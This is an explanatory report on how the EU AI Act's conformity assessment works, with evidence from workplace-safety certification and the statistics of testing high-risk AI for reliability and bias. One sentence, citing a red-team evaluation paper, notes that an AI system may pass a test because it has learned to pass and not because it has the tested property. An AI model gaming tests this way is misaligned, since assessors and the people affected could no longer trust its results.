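Article 17 also calls for the quality management system to include tests before, during and after development, and for the provider to set how often they take place. The draft distinguishes verification, which confirms that the AI system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which also checks whether those requirements suit the intended purpose. Verification might confirm that the ranking tool agrees with past recruiters in 90% of cases, but if those recruiters discriminated, validation should reveal that agreeing with them is a poor target.

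The draft defines a complaint broadly, as any statement that a system breaks the applicable rules or has caused harm, and the person complaining need not be a customer. A rejected applicant could complain to the provider if she knew which tool the employer had used. The draft also defines corrective action as removing the cause of a failure and preventing it from happening again. If the tool marks down a deaf applicant because her CV names a school for the deaf, the employer can put her back on the list, but the provider has to find out why the school's name lowered her score and stop this from happening to other applicants.

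A quality management system helps a firm carry out its decisions more consistently, including bad ones. If the firm has chosen a lenient limit for bias, good procedures will help it meet that limit every time. The draft standard lets a provider meet an essential requirement with its own technical solution, and gives the example of a maker of fall detectors that develops one after a detailed risk assessment. Many firms will have to do something similar until the other harmonised standards are ready.

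### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Firms that develop or merely use AI can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that the Commission found unsuitable for Article 17. An outside auditor checks whether a firm's policies, responsibilities and procedures meet the standard. The certificate applies to this management system, so a recruiter who sees it cannot conclude that anyone tested a particular ranking tool for bias.

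The purpose is also different. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to its own objectives as well as risks to other people, whereas the European draft on risk management is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". If a hiring tool unfairly rejects an applicant, the firm risks a lawsuit, but the applicant is harmed even if she never sues. ISO/IEC 42001 does overlap with EN 18286, whose draft has an annex matching the clauses of the two standards. A certified firm can therefore reuse some of its procedures, but it still has to apply the Act's requirements to each high-risk system.

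No one appears to have studied whether firms with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate produce AI systems that cause less harm. Researchers would need comparable records of harm from certified and uncertified firms, and an AI system's unfair rankings, for example, leave no such records. The closest well-studied equivalent is a standard for workplace safety, a field in which governments have collected injury data for decades.

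### Evidence from workplace safety

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published OHSAS 18001 in 1999. The standard required an organisation to identify hazards to its workers, assess the risks, introduce controls and keep measuring the results. Like the draft risk management standard for AI, it set no acceptable level of harm, so a site with a high injury rate could still qualify. ISO 45001, a similar international standard, has since replaced it.

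*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) provides the best evidence that a standard of this type reduces harm. The researchers combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with workplace-level injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They estimated that certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

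Two sources from the certification industry give more detail on an earlier version of the research. In LRQA's podcast *ISO 45001* (2022), Martin Cottam, who chaired the ISO committee on occupational health and safety, said that ten certification bodies had supplied records of just over 1,300 certifications. The government survey goes to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private firms must answer it by law. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* reports that the analysis covered roughly 300 certified workplaces. Certification bodies profit from results like these, but they did not supply the injury figures.

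To isolate the effect of certification, the researchers first matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one using a propensity score. This score is an estimate of how likely a workplace is to seek certification, given its recorded characteristics. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups over several years, a method called difference-in-differences.

Suppose both groups start with an average of 5 injury cases a year. The certified group's average falls to 3.6, a drop of 28%, and the comparison group's falls to 4.5, a drop of 10%. Injuries fell in the comparison group without certification, perhaps because machinery became safer everywhere, so the full 28% drop can't be attributed to certification. The certified group ends with 20% fewer cases than the comparison group.

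Viswanathan and colleagues also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Cottam reported that, in the earlier version, each additional injury or illness case was associated with 21% lower odds of certification within the next two years, and each additional case severe enough to involve lost time with 36% lower odds. A buyer can therefore treat a certificate as a sign of a safer workplace, even if the standard did not make it safer. This selection also makes it harder to tell what the standard achieved.

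### Did the standard make the firms safer?

Matching can adjust only for factors in the records. A new director who cares about safety may seek certification and, in the same year, replace old machines and dismiss reckless supervisors. Difference-in-differences controls for lasting differences between workplaces, but it cannot separate the effect of the certificate from the effects of these other changes.

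Matching workplaces on past injuries can even make a standard seem to prevent injuries when it has no effect. Suppose certified workplaces normally have four injuries a year, and researchers pair them with uncertified workplaces that also had four last year. Some of the uncertified workplaces normally have six and had a lucky year. When they return to six, the standard seems to have prevented two injuries. Looking back several years, as the American researchers did, reduces this problem but may not remove it.

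A Danish study gives more reason for caution. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones between 2010 and 2018. The certified workplaces already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before they received the certificate. The difference was practically the same three years after certification, at 15%. The researchers found no reduction in reportable accidents overall either.

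Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations. The workplaces that sought certification may already have been safer, or they may have become safer while preparing for it. The second explanation would be more encouraging for the AI Act's approach, which depends largely on what providers do before an assessment. The Danish data are not enough to tell which is right.

Danish rules may also have hidden some of the benefit. The labour inspectorate did not visit certified workplaces (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*). If the standard prevented some accidents and the lack of inspections allowed others, the two effects could have cancelled out. The exemption also gave firms a reason unrelated to safety to seek the certificate.

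A process standard plausibly reduces harm, but the 20% estimate from the United States is probably too uncertain to apply elsewhere, and there are further reasons not to apply it to AI. Employers have a financial interest in preventing injuries. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) lists compensation, medical treatment, insurance premiums, overtime and training new staff among the costs of an injury. The maker of a ranking tool pays nothing when the tool wrongly rejects an applicant, unless someone discovers the mistake and takes action. On the other hand, a provider can correct a model once and send the update to every customer, whereas safety at work depends on what many people do every day.

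The firms also differ, because certification to OHSAS 18001 was voluntary and the studies cover organisations that chose it. Article 17 will apply to every provider of a high-risk system, including those that would not have volunteered. These firms may have more faults to correct, but they also have more reason to do the minimum.

### Compliance on paper only

A firm can write all the required documents without changing how it builds its product. Researchers call this symbolic adoption or decoupling. Lo and colleagues describe the theory that a supplier may obtain safety certification mainly to keep large customers that ask for it, such as Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors. If certification served only this purpose, certified firms would sell more, but their safety and productivity would stay the same.

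Lo and colleagues studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges. Sales grew after certification, but safety, labour productivity and profitability also improved. The gains were larger in firms with more complex operations and less slack between production steps. This counts against the idea that certification is generally an empty gesture, at least among large manufacturers, though selection could also have affected these results.

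Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, found much less benefit in a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms. Certified firms reported 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and other firms 62, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fatal accidents were significantly more common in certified firms, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05. This does not show that certification causes deaths, because certification was more common in dangerous industries and the study compared firms at one point in time rather than before and after certification. The result is compatible with the American finding that safer workplaces seek certification, since the safer sites within a dangerous industry may be the ones that apply.

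Madsen and colleagues looked at the steps between certification and accident rates, because accident rates alone cannot show whether a firm changed its practice. In theory, certification exposes weak procedures, the firm improves them, the better procedures lead to practical measures such as fall protection or quieter machines, and injuries decline. A firm that complies only on paper improves its procedures but does not take the practical measures.

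The researchers compared survey answers from 630 certified workplaces and 1,917 uncertified ones, all of which had a safety committee. They scored procedures, such as risk assessments, separately from practical prevention. Certified workplaces scored higher on both, so certification generally did not mean empty paperwork. But a small group of certified workplaces had extensive procedures and little prevention, and another small group made considerably less effort overall than uncertified workplaces. Managers and employee representatives at the workplaces answered the survey, and they may have overstated their efforts.

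Madsen and colleagues drew on an earlier review of the research to identify what helps a safety system work in practice. It helps when managers give the system priority, the organisation builds up knowledge, and staff adapt the system to their own needs and make it part of their ordinary work. Someone also has to make sure that policies lead to practical measures. A firm that buys template documents and gives them to its compliance department may have none of this.

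The order of events helps show whether an AI provider's risk file led to changes in its system. One firm might identify career gaps as a hazard in its risk file, after which its engineers remove the employment dates and record test results from before and after the change. Another might have a consultant write a similar file once the tool is finished, without anyone altering the code. Because the two files may look equally good, an assessor also needs the version history and test results to tell the firms apart.

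## The two routes of assessment: the provider or an outside body

Article 43 of the AI Act provides two routes for assessing high-risk systems. Most follow internal control, set out in Annex VI, in which the provider checks its own system, including the risk file. Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an outside body, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The type of system determines the route, and therefore whether anyone outside the firm sees the evidence before the system goes on sale.

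### Which system takes which route

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Annex III, point 1, in all other cases | A notified body |
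| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | The provider or a notified body, depending on the law for that product |
| Machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I | Depends on the law for that product; Article 43 does not apply |

The firm with the tool that ranks job applicants will therefore do its own assessment, as will firms whose systems mark exams or score loan applicants. These firms may hire outside auditors, but the auditors' reports have no special legal status. Legislators explained in the Act's preamble that professional certifiers had gained their experience in product safety, so outside assessment of other systems should stay limited at first. The Commission can extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8 without a new law, but it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for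 the extra work. Nobody can collect evidence on how well internal control prevents harm until the duties apply.

The biometric systems in point 1 identify people remotely, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. A provider may assess such a system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. It needs a notified body if neither exists, or if it has followed only part of a standard. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses the restricted part.

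The Commission has not yet cited any standard for the essential requirements, so every biometric system would need a notified body if the duties applied today. This will gradually change as the Commission cites standards, but a provider probably needs standards for all the essential requirements before it can rely on internal control. Delays in writing standards therefore also increase demand for outside assessors.

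If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes that role, according to a guide to conformity assessment from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025). The authority that approves a face recognition system for the police may also have to decide whether to withdraw it.

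### AI inside regulated products

A manufacturer of a product in Section A follows the procedure in that product's own law, and the AI Act's essential requirements become part of the assessment. According to AESIA's summary of these laws, lifts and cableways always need a notified body. Toys need one if the manufacturer has not fully followed the harmonised standards for toys. Whether medical devices and pressure equipment need one depends on the product.

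Not all high-risk AI in Annex I products needs an outside assessment. Article 6 classes such a system as high-risk only if the product has to undergo one, but some product laws that require a notified body in principle let manufacturers avoid using one by following standards. In the Digital Omnibus, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, legislators clarified that manufacturers keep this option even when their product contains a high-risk AI system as a safety component.

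Suppose a firm makes a ride-on toy car with a camera and an AI system that brakes for obstacles. If the firm has followed all the relevant toy standards, toy law may allow it to assess the car itself. Under the AI Act, it can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the essential requirements for AI. The firm could not meet that condition today, so self-assessment is likely to matter more after 2028 than when the duties begin.

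The Digital Omnibus also clarified two exceptions. A product does not make its AI system high-risk if it needs outside assessment only for risks, such as radio interference, that do not affect health and safety. Machinery is now in Section B and follows its own regulation. AESIA notes that this regulation requires a notified body for safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning.

The amendment increased scrutiny in one respect. For products in Section A, the earlier text of Article 43 applied only the Annex VII rules on documents, data, tests and models. The new text adds assessment and later surveillance of the quality management system.

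Other changes could reduce what assessors check. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that the matching requirements can be limited. The changes may go further for medical devices. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position, which is not yet law, on a reform of medical device rules. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* describes the reform as simplifying approval. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, though it has a commercial interest in the outcome because its members sell such checks.

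### Internal control step by step

The firm with the ranking tool has to complete three checks under Annex VI and then three formalities:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, which lists 13 elements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the essential requirements.
3. It checks that the design and development process, and the plans for post-market monitoring, match the documentation.
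4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and so takes legal responsibility for the result.
5. It affixes the CE marking, which can be digital for software.
6. It registers itself and the tool in the EU database.

Annex VI describes the first three steps in only three sentences, none of which mentions a test. The provider "examines the information contained in the technical documentation", which should include earlier test results. AESIA goes further in its non-binding guide, which advises providers to choose a method for each requirement, such as checking documents or testing the system, and to record what they did. It also advises giving the third step to qualified staff who know the system.

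A conscientious firm might ask an engineer who did not build the tool to repeat the tests with paired CVs. She might find that the documentation describes version 2.1 while the sales team is about to ship version 2.3, which again penalizes career gaps. Another firm might only have a compliance officer confirm that the file contains a heading for every article. Both firms would sign the same kind of declaration and affix the same marking.

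An employer cannot use these signs to tell the two tools apart. The provider must keep its documentation ready for the market surveillance authority, but does not have to send it to anyone before sale. Annex VI also does not provide for a formal refusal. A provider that finds a fault is supposed to correct it and check again, and no outsider learns that the first check failed.

A provider that assesses its own system already has the data, the model and the engineers who can explain a strange result, and it can repeat a check the same day. An outside assessor has to request all of this. A careful provider may therefore find more faults than a notified body would, and correct them sooner. Internal control is weaker when the provider is careless, because it relies on people to find the faults in their own work.

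### Assessment by a notified body

Under Annex VII, a provider of software that infers customers' emotions from their faces would apply to a notified body of its choice. It must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to any other notified body. This prevents it from applying to several at once and choosing the most favourable decision, although it can still look for a lenient body before it applies.

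The notified body first audits the provider's quality management system, decides whether it meets Article 17, and gives the provider its reasons. If the provider later wants to change that system or add a product to it, the notified body must examine the change.

The notified body then reviews the technical documentation for the emotion recognition software. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, including by remote connection, so it can check claims in the file. For example, if the provider reports similar accuracy for young and old customers, it can count how many old faces the test data contained.

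If the evidence is insufficient, the notified body can ask for more or require the provider to run further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must run adequate tests itself, which may require data that the provider has never used. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of notified bodies for medical devices, states that these bodies may need independent, well-documented datasets. Before the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties, the association expected the European Health Data Space, a planned system for sharing health data, to come too late to help when those duties began.

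A notified body may request access to the model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. Intellectual property and trade secret law still applies. These conditions protect the model, which is the provider's most valuable asset, but they also mean that an assessor will usually judge the system from documents, data and outputs, without looking inside the model.

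If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. The provider then signs the declaration and affixes the CE marking with the notified body's number. The certificate is valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the provider can apply to extend it after a reassessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the text of the Act, shows that the amendment did not change these rules.

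If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the problem is the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. According to AESIA, a provider can appeal against a refusal, but cannot apply again unless it has changed the system or the documentation.

Assessors may rarely issue a formal refusal, even when a system falls short. AESIA reports that notified bodies often decline applications at the outset for products they can see will not pass, and manufacturers then correct the faults. If the same happens with AI, few refusals will not show that assessors are lenient. To judge leniency, researchers would need to know how often providers withdrew or changed a system after an assessor's first questions.

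After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits, and the provider must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests the system. The auditors can also retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits. For medical devices, AESIA describes annual audits, unannounced visits and recertification every five years. Changes to a certified AI system can require a fresh assessment.

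Unlike internal control, the outside route involves a notified body that reviews the provider's documentation, can demand more tests, and can withhold the certificate. Notified bodies may not use these powers rigorously, however, because the provider chooses and pays them.

### A self-certification carried out in practice

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) provides the closest practical example of internal control. The researchers assessed facial emotion recognition software for an art installation called RIOT. Visitors watch an interactive film while a webcam records their faces, and the film changes according to the emotions the software detects. The original software was no longer maintained, so the researchers rebuilt it, which let them correct the faults they found.

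The researchers used the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. They assessed reliability and fairness but left out autonomy and control, transparency, safety and security, and data protection, partly for lack of time.

The first version failed on fairness because its data included no information on people's age, race or gender, so nobody could calculate whether it worked equally well for different groups. Testing also revealed a reliability problem that the documentation had obscured. The software chose correctly among anger, fear, calm and surprise in about 54% of cases, but its average confidence was only about 27%, compared with 25% if it had spread the probability evenly. The entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 (ln 4) for four options.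 So the model gave the four emotions almost equal probability, even when its first choice was right.

Autischer and colleagues replaced the network of about 1,700 adjustable parameters with one of more than 300,000. They added a third set of photographs and trained the software on images altered to simulate dark rooms, blur and head coverings. They also used software to label the images by estimated gender, race and age.

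Accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 79%. The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because the earlier figure comes from validation data and the new one from a test on a different mix of images. Higher confidence is not necessarily an improvement either, since the new model's average confidence was about ten percentage points higher than its accuracy.

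The fairness results show how much an assessment depends on the assessor's judgement. Accuracy was about 70% for women and 66% for men, and ranged from 62% for African-American faces to nearly 70% for Caucasian ones. The researchers considered these gaps acceptable. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers could not find more training data for this older group and noted that elderly people were not the installation's main audience. They recorded the weakness as a known limitation and passed the software on fairness, but wrote that the problem would have to be solved before the software was put to other uses.

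Excusing this failure may be reasonable for an art installation, but the people who decided to excuse it also built the software. An outside assessor might have made the same decision, or might have insisted that the provider exclude older visitors from the intended purpose.

The exercise was not a legal conformity assessment. Fraunhofer completed the catalogue before the AI Act was final, and it is not a harmonised standard. The researchers covered only part of what the Act requires. They did not establish a quality management system under Article 17, set up post-market monitoring or issue an EU declaration of conformity. More fundamentally, emotion recognition is a biometric use, so under Article 43 a provider could not choose internal control without harmonised standards or common specifications.

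The study still provides some evidence that self-assessment can change a system as well as its paperwork, because the catalogue's questions led the researchers to collect missing information and rebuild the model. However, this is a single case, and the assessors wanted to learn about certification, whereas a firm facing a launch date and a waiting customer might have stopped at the 54%.

### Information from the model's supplier

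Both routes depend on the provider's ability to document its system. This is difficult if the most important part belongs to another company. The firm with the ranking tool might build it on a general-purpose language model accessed over the internet. It can test the finished tool with paired CVs, but it may not know what data the supplier used or when the next update will change the scores.

Article 25, as amended, deals with two situations. In the first, a firm turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by selling an office assistant as a tool for ranking applicants. That firm becomes the provider and takes on the duties. The original provider must cooperate and, where relevant, supply three things:

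- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information on known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms of use could be enough. This protects a provider that never intended its office assistant to be used to judge people. A firm that ignores the restriction has to assess the system without the original provider's help. It should then conclude that it cannot show compliance, but under internal control the firm alone makes that judgement.

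In the second situation, a provider builds its high-risk system from a supplier's model, tools or services. The two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs in order to comply fully. For the ranking tool, the contract could require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses with certain languages, announce updates in advance and keep the old version available until the firm has repeated its tests.

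Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from having to make an agreement with the provider, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The developer of such a model may therefore need an agreement even if anyone can download the model. It is unclear how this will work when thousands of firms use the same download and the developer knows none of them.

The Digital Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching these duties. That gives suppliers a reason to cooperate, but a start-up will still have little bargaining power against a large model company. Annex VII also has no specific rule for data or parameters that only a supplier holds. If a notified body asks for them, whether the provider can give access depends on its contract with the supplier. A provider that negotiates this access late may be unable to get its finished product certified.

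### The AI Office as assessor

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, a role in conformity assessment. Under Article 75, the Office supervises AI systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for Annex I products, critical infrastructure and some systems used in law enforcement, finance and justice. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

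If such a system is high-risk and needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for having it assessed and tested before sale. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The Commission can immediately withdraw the delegation from a body that performs badly. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly.

This could weaken the usual commercial relationship between provider and assessor, because the notified body also answers to the Commission. The amendment does not specify who chooses the notified body in each case. If the Commission chooses, a provider cannot seek out the most lenient one.

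The new role covers few systems, however. Providers assess most Annex III systems through internal control, and the exception for Annex I products removes most of the others. The remaining systems are mainly biometric, such as an emotion recognition system that a model developer builds on its own model. If the same company sold a hiring tool based on that model, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the company itself would assess it before sale.

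### How many assessors there are

*Article 35* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of the notified bodies designated under the Act. For EU product law in general, the Commission uses a database called NANDO. No published source appears to give a count of the bodies designated for AI so far, so their number and the number of assessments they could handle are unclear.

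Designation of notified bodies seems to have been slow, judging by the state of the national authorities. A notifying authority has to examine and designate a notified body in its country before that body can start work. Member states were supposed to have such authorities by August 2025, but on 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, only 9 of the 27 had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Another 12 had made partial progress, and 6 had designated neither.

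Some countries have advanced since then. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* reported on 10 July 2026 that Germany's upper house had cleared the country's implementing law, and called for effective procedures for designating assessors to be developed quickly. A provider can also choose a notified body in another member state, so a lack of them in one country need not stop it.

Designation also depends on expertise. Under a new Annex XIV, notified bodies apply to be designated for particular kinds of system. The annex has separate categories for products, for biometric uses, and for technologies such as machine learning on text or on images, generative AI, and agentic AI. A body that knows lifts well may have no staff who can assess a language model. Any one provider will therefore be able to choose from only some of the notified bodies.

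Legislators introduced two measures to help outside bodies start assessing high-risk AI sooner. First, a body that already assesses products in Section A of Annex I can apply for designation under the AI Act through a single application and one combined examination, where the product law provides for it. Second, such a body may assess high-risk AI in those products before it is designated, if authorities have already checked certain points, including its independence and competence. It must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it could end about six months before the duties for Annex I products begin, and a body still awaiting designation might then have to stop its assessments.

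Existing assessors are slow. AESIA reports that medical device assessments in Spain, which has a single notified body for them, used to take 6 to 12 months on average and now take up to 18. If assessing a biometric system took 12 months, a provider that wanted to launch one on 2 December 2027 would need to apply by early December 2026. AI assessments may be faster, since medical devices also need clinical evidence, but the assessors will be new to the work.

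A shortage of notified bodies could affect safety in two ways. Providers might wait for an assessment, which would keep both good and bad systems off the market. Or notified bodies might shorten their examinations to clear the queue, which would make their certificates less reliable than buyers assume.

### What an assessment costs

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000 and that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the system's cost. These estimates predate the final text of the Act, and there appears to be no newer official figure per system.

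The estimate is also an average. A first assessment under Annex VII includes an audit of the whole quality management system, so a firm with one AI system pays more per system than a firm with twenty. Notified bodies must reduce their fees for a small firm in proportion to its size, but the firm still has to pay its own staff to prepare the evidence and answer questions. Delaying a launch by a year may also cost the firm more than the fee.

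For widely used systems, even the upper figure is small per person affected. If a ranking tool processed 200,000 applicants, a verification cost of €7,500 would come to less than four cents each. The cost is harder to justify for a specialised tool with one customer and a few dozen applicants a year. The Act assigns both tools to internal control, so the number of people a system affects has no influence on whether an outside body examines it.

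## What tests can show about reliability, robustness and bias

Whichever assessment route a system takes, someone has to decide what its test results prove. A test covers a few hundred or a few thousand cases, while the system may process millions after it goes on sale. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, names three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from behaviour in a test. There must be enough cases to tell a real difference from chance, the cases must resemble those in actual use, and the system must pass because it has the property being tested rather than because it has learned to pass. Assessors can check the first condition by calculation, but judging the other two takes knowledge of the system and the people it affects.

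### What a clean test proves

Suppose the firm wants to show that its ranking tool reads CVs correctly. Its engineers test the tool on 300 CVs, and it extracts every job and qualification without a mistake. The tool's failure rate may still be above zero, because a sample of 300 can easily miss a rare fault.

If the tool fails on a share p of all CVs, the probability that it gets n independent CVs right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that fails on 1% of CVs therefore has about a 5% chance of getting 300 right, and a worse tool has a smaller chance. If the tool gets all 300 right, statisticians call 1% the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate. For n CVs without a failure, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) call this the "Rule of 3" in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, a guide for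 Britain's National Physical Laboratory. According to a NIST presentation (2015), the rule works satisfactorily for 30 or more tests.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | About 1 in a billion |

If an AI system passes 300 tests without a failure, an assessor may conclude that its failure rate is probably below 1%. For a tool that reads CVs, that could still mean nearly 2,000 misread CVs among 200,000 applicants. That rate may be tolerable if applicants can check and correct what the tool extracted, but not if the failures injure people. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the aviation limit for safety-critical functions such as flight control, which is one failure in a billion working hours. According to *How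 Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a one-in-a-billion failure rate by sampling alone takes roughly three billion runs without a failure.

The 95% confidence level describes the test method, not any particular tool. Suppose providers submit 1,000 tools, of which 900 fail on 1% of CVs and 100 never fail. By luck, about 44 of the faulty tools will get through a test of 300 CVs without a failure. All 100 good tools will pass too, so about 30% of the tools that pass will be faulty. An assessor who has reason to expect poor systems should ask for a larger sample than the standard one.

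A provider can also get a clean result by repeating a test often enough. If it runs ten fresh tests of 300 CVs each on a tool with a 1% failure rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test finds no failures. An assessor who sees only that test will be misled, so the provider's file should include the failed tests as well.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many systems that are good enough. A tool that fails on 0.5% of CVs is well within a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of processing 300 CVs without a mistake. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) deals with systems whose true failure rate is about half the permitted one by setting the risks of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting a system in advance. If the test used about 2,600 CVs and permitted up to 17 failures, the 0.5% tool would pass about nine times in ten, while a tool that fails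 on 1% of CVs would pass less than one time in twenty.

Makers of medical devices already use this arithmetic. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes how automated visual inspection is validated for high-risk devices such as pacemakers and stents. The usual target for high-risk inspections is 95% confidence that the system detects at least 99% of defects, which requires testing it on 299 defective units with no misses. Defective units can be hard to find. If one device in 10,000 has the defect, the manufacturer would have to go through about three million devices to collect 299 real examples. Industry guidance permits artificial defects when real ones are unavailable, but the result then depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

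### Averages, small groups and bias

Most AI systems make some mistakes in any sizeable test, so the assessor has to estimate a system's accuracy from the rate observed. If the ranking tool agrees with expert reviewers on 90% of 1,000 CVs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points. The assessor can conclude that the tool's accuracy on CVs of this kind is probably between 88% and 92%.

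Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 applicants are deaf, and that the tool also judges 90% of them correctly. The margin of error for this group is 8.3 points, so the tool's accuracy could be anywhere from about 82% to 98%. If the firm has set a minimum of 85%, the tool passes for applicants overall, but the assessor cannot tell whether it passes for deaf applicants. To get the same precision as for the whole sample, the firm would need the CVs of 1,000 deaf applicants.

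Measuring rare errors requires large samples. Mansfield and Wayman's "Rule of 30" recommends running a test until it has produced at least 30 errors, which gives 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. If a face recognition system fails to recognise the right person 30 times in 3,000 independent attempts, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

Tests for bias compare two groups, so the result carries the uncertainty in both groups' rates. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.80. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination in hiring, although the AI Act sets no such figure. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.3. An assessor can conclude only that the test was too small, because the result is compatible both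 with a tool that shortlists women half as often as men and with one that favours women.

With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same shortlisting rates, the interval narrows to between 0.69 and 0.93. The assessor can then say that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but still cannot tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80.

A firm that wants to report "no significant difference" can thus improve its chances by testing fewer people. The assessor can remove this incentive by requiring the whole interval to lie above the limit of 0.80. A tool that shortlisted exactly 30% of both groups would then need about 360 applicants in each to meet the requirement. Comparing many groups can produce the opposite error. A firm that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the tool treats everyone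 alike. The assessor should ask the firm to repeat the test on new data before treating a single such finding as proof of bias.

### Whether the cases resemble real ones

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent and come from the population on which deployers will use the system. Tests of biometric systems often break the first assumption because testers ask the same volunteers to try repeatedly. Mansfield and Wayman warn that ten attempts by each of 100 people provide less certainty than one attempt by each of 1,000. If each person's attempts always succeed or fail together, 300 error-free attempts by 30 people count as only 30 tests, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 10% instead of 1%. CVs that engineers generate from a few templates have the same weakness.

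Volunteers also differ from the public. In their 2002 guide, Mansfield and Wayman note that a volunteer group may lack people with unusual features, people with regular jobs and physically disabled people, and that those who most object to the technology are unlikely to take part. They add that beyond a certain sample size, errors from an unrepresentative group outweigh those from testing too few people. Doubling such a sample narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the bias. The current international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1 (ISO, 2021), also covers how testers should record their data.

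*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a stricter way of reporting results, in which each claim should include the mix of uses for which it holds, since the actual mix may differ. Suppose the ranking tool misjudges 2% of applicants for office jobs and 12% of applicants for apprenticeships. If the declared mix is 95% office jobs and 5% apprenticeships, the overall error rate is 2.5%. An employer that uses the tool for 60% office jobs and 40% apprenticeships will see an error rate of 6%, although the tool has not changed and the test was correct. Reporting error rates separately for each use would let this employer calculate its own overall rate.

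### Metric, data and threshold as value choices

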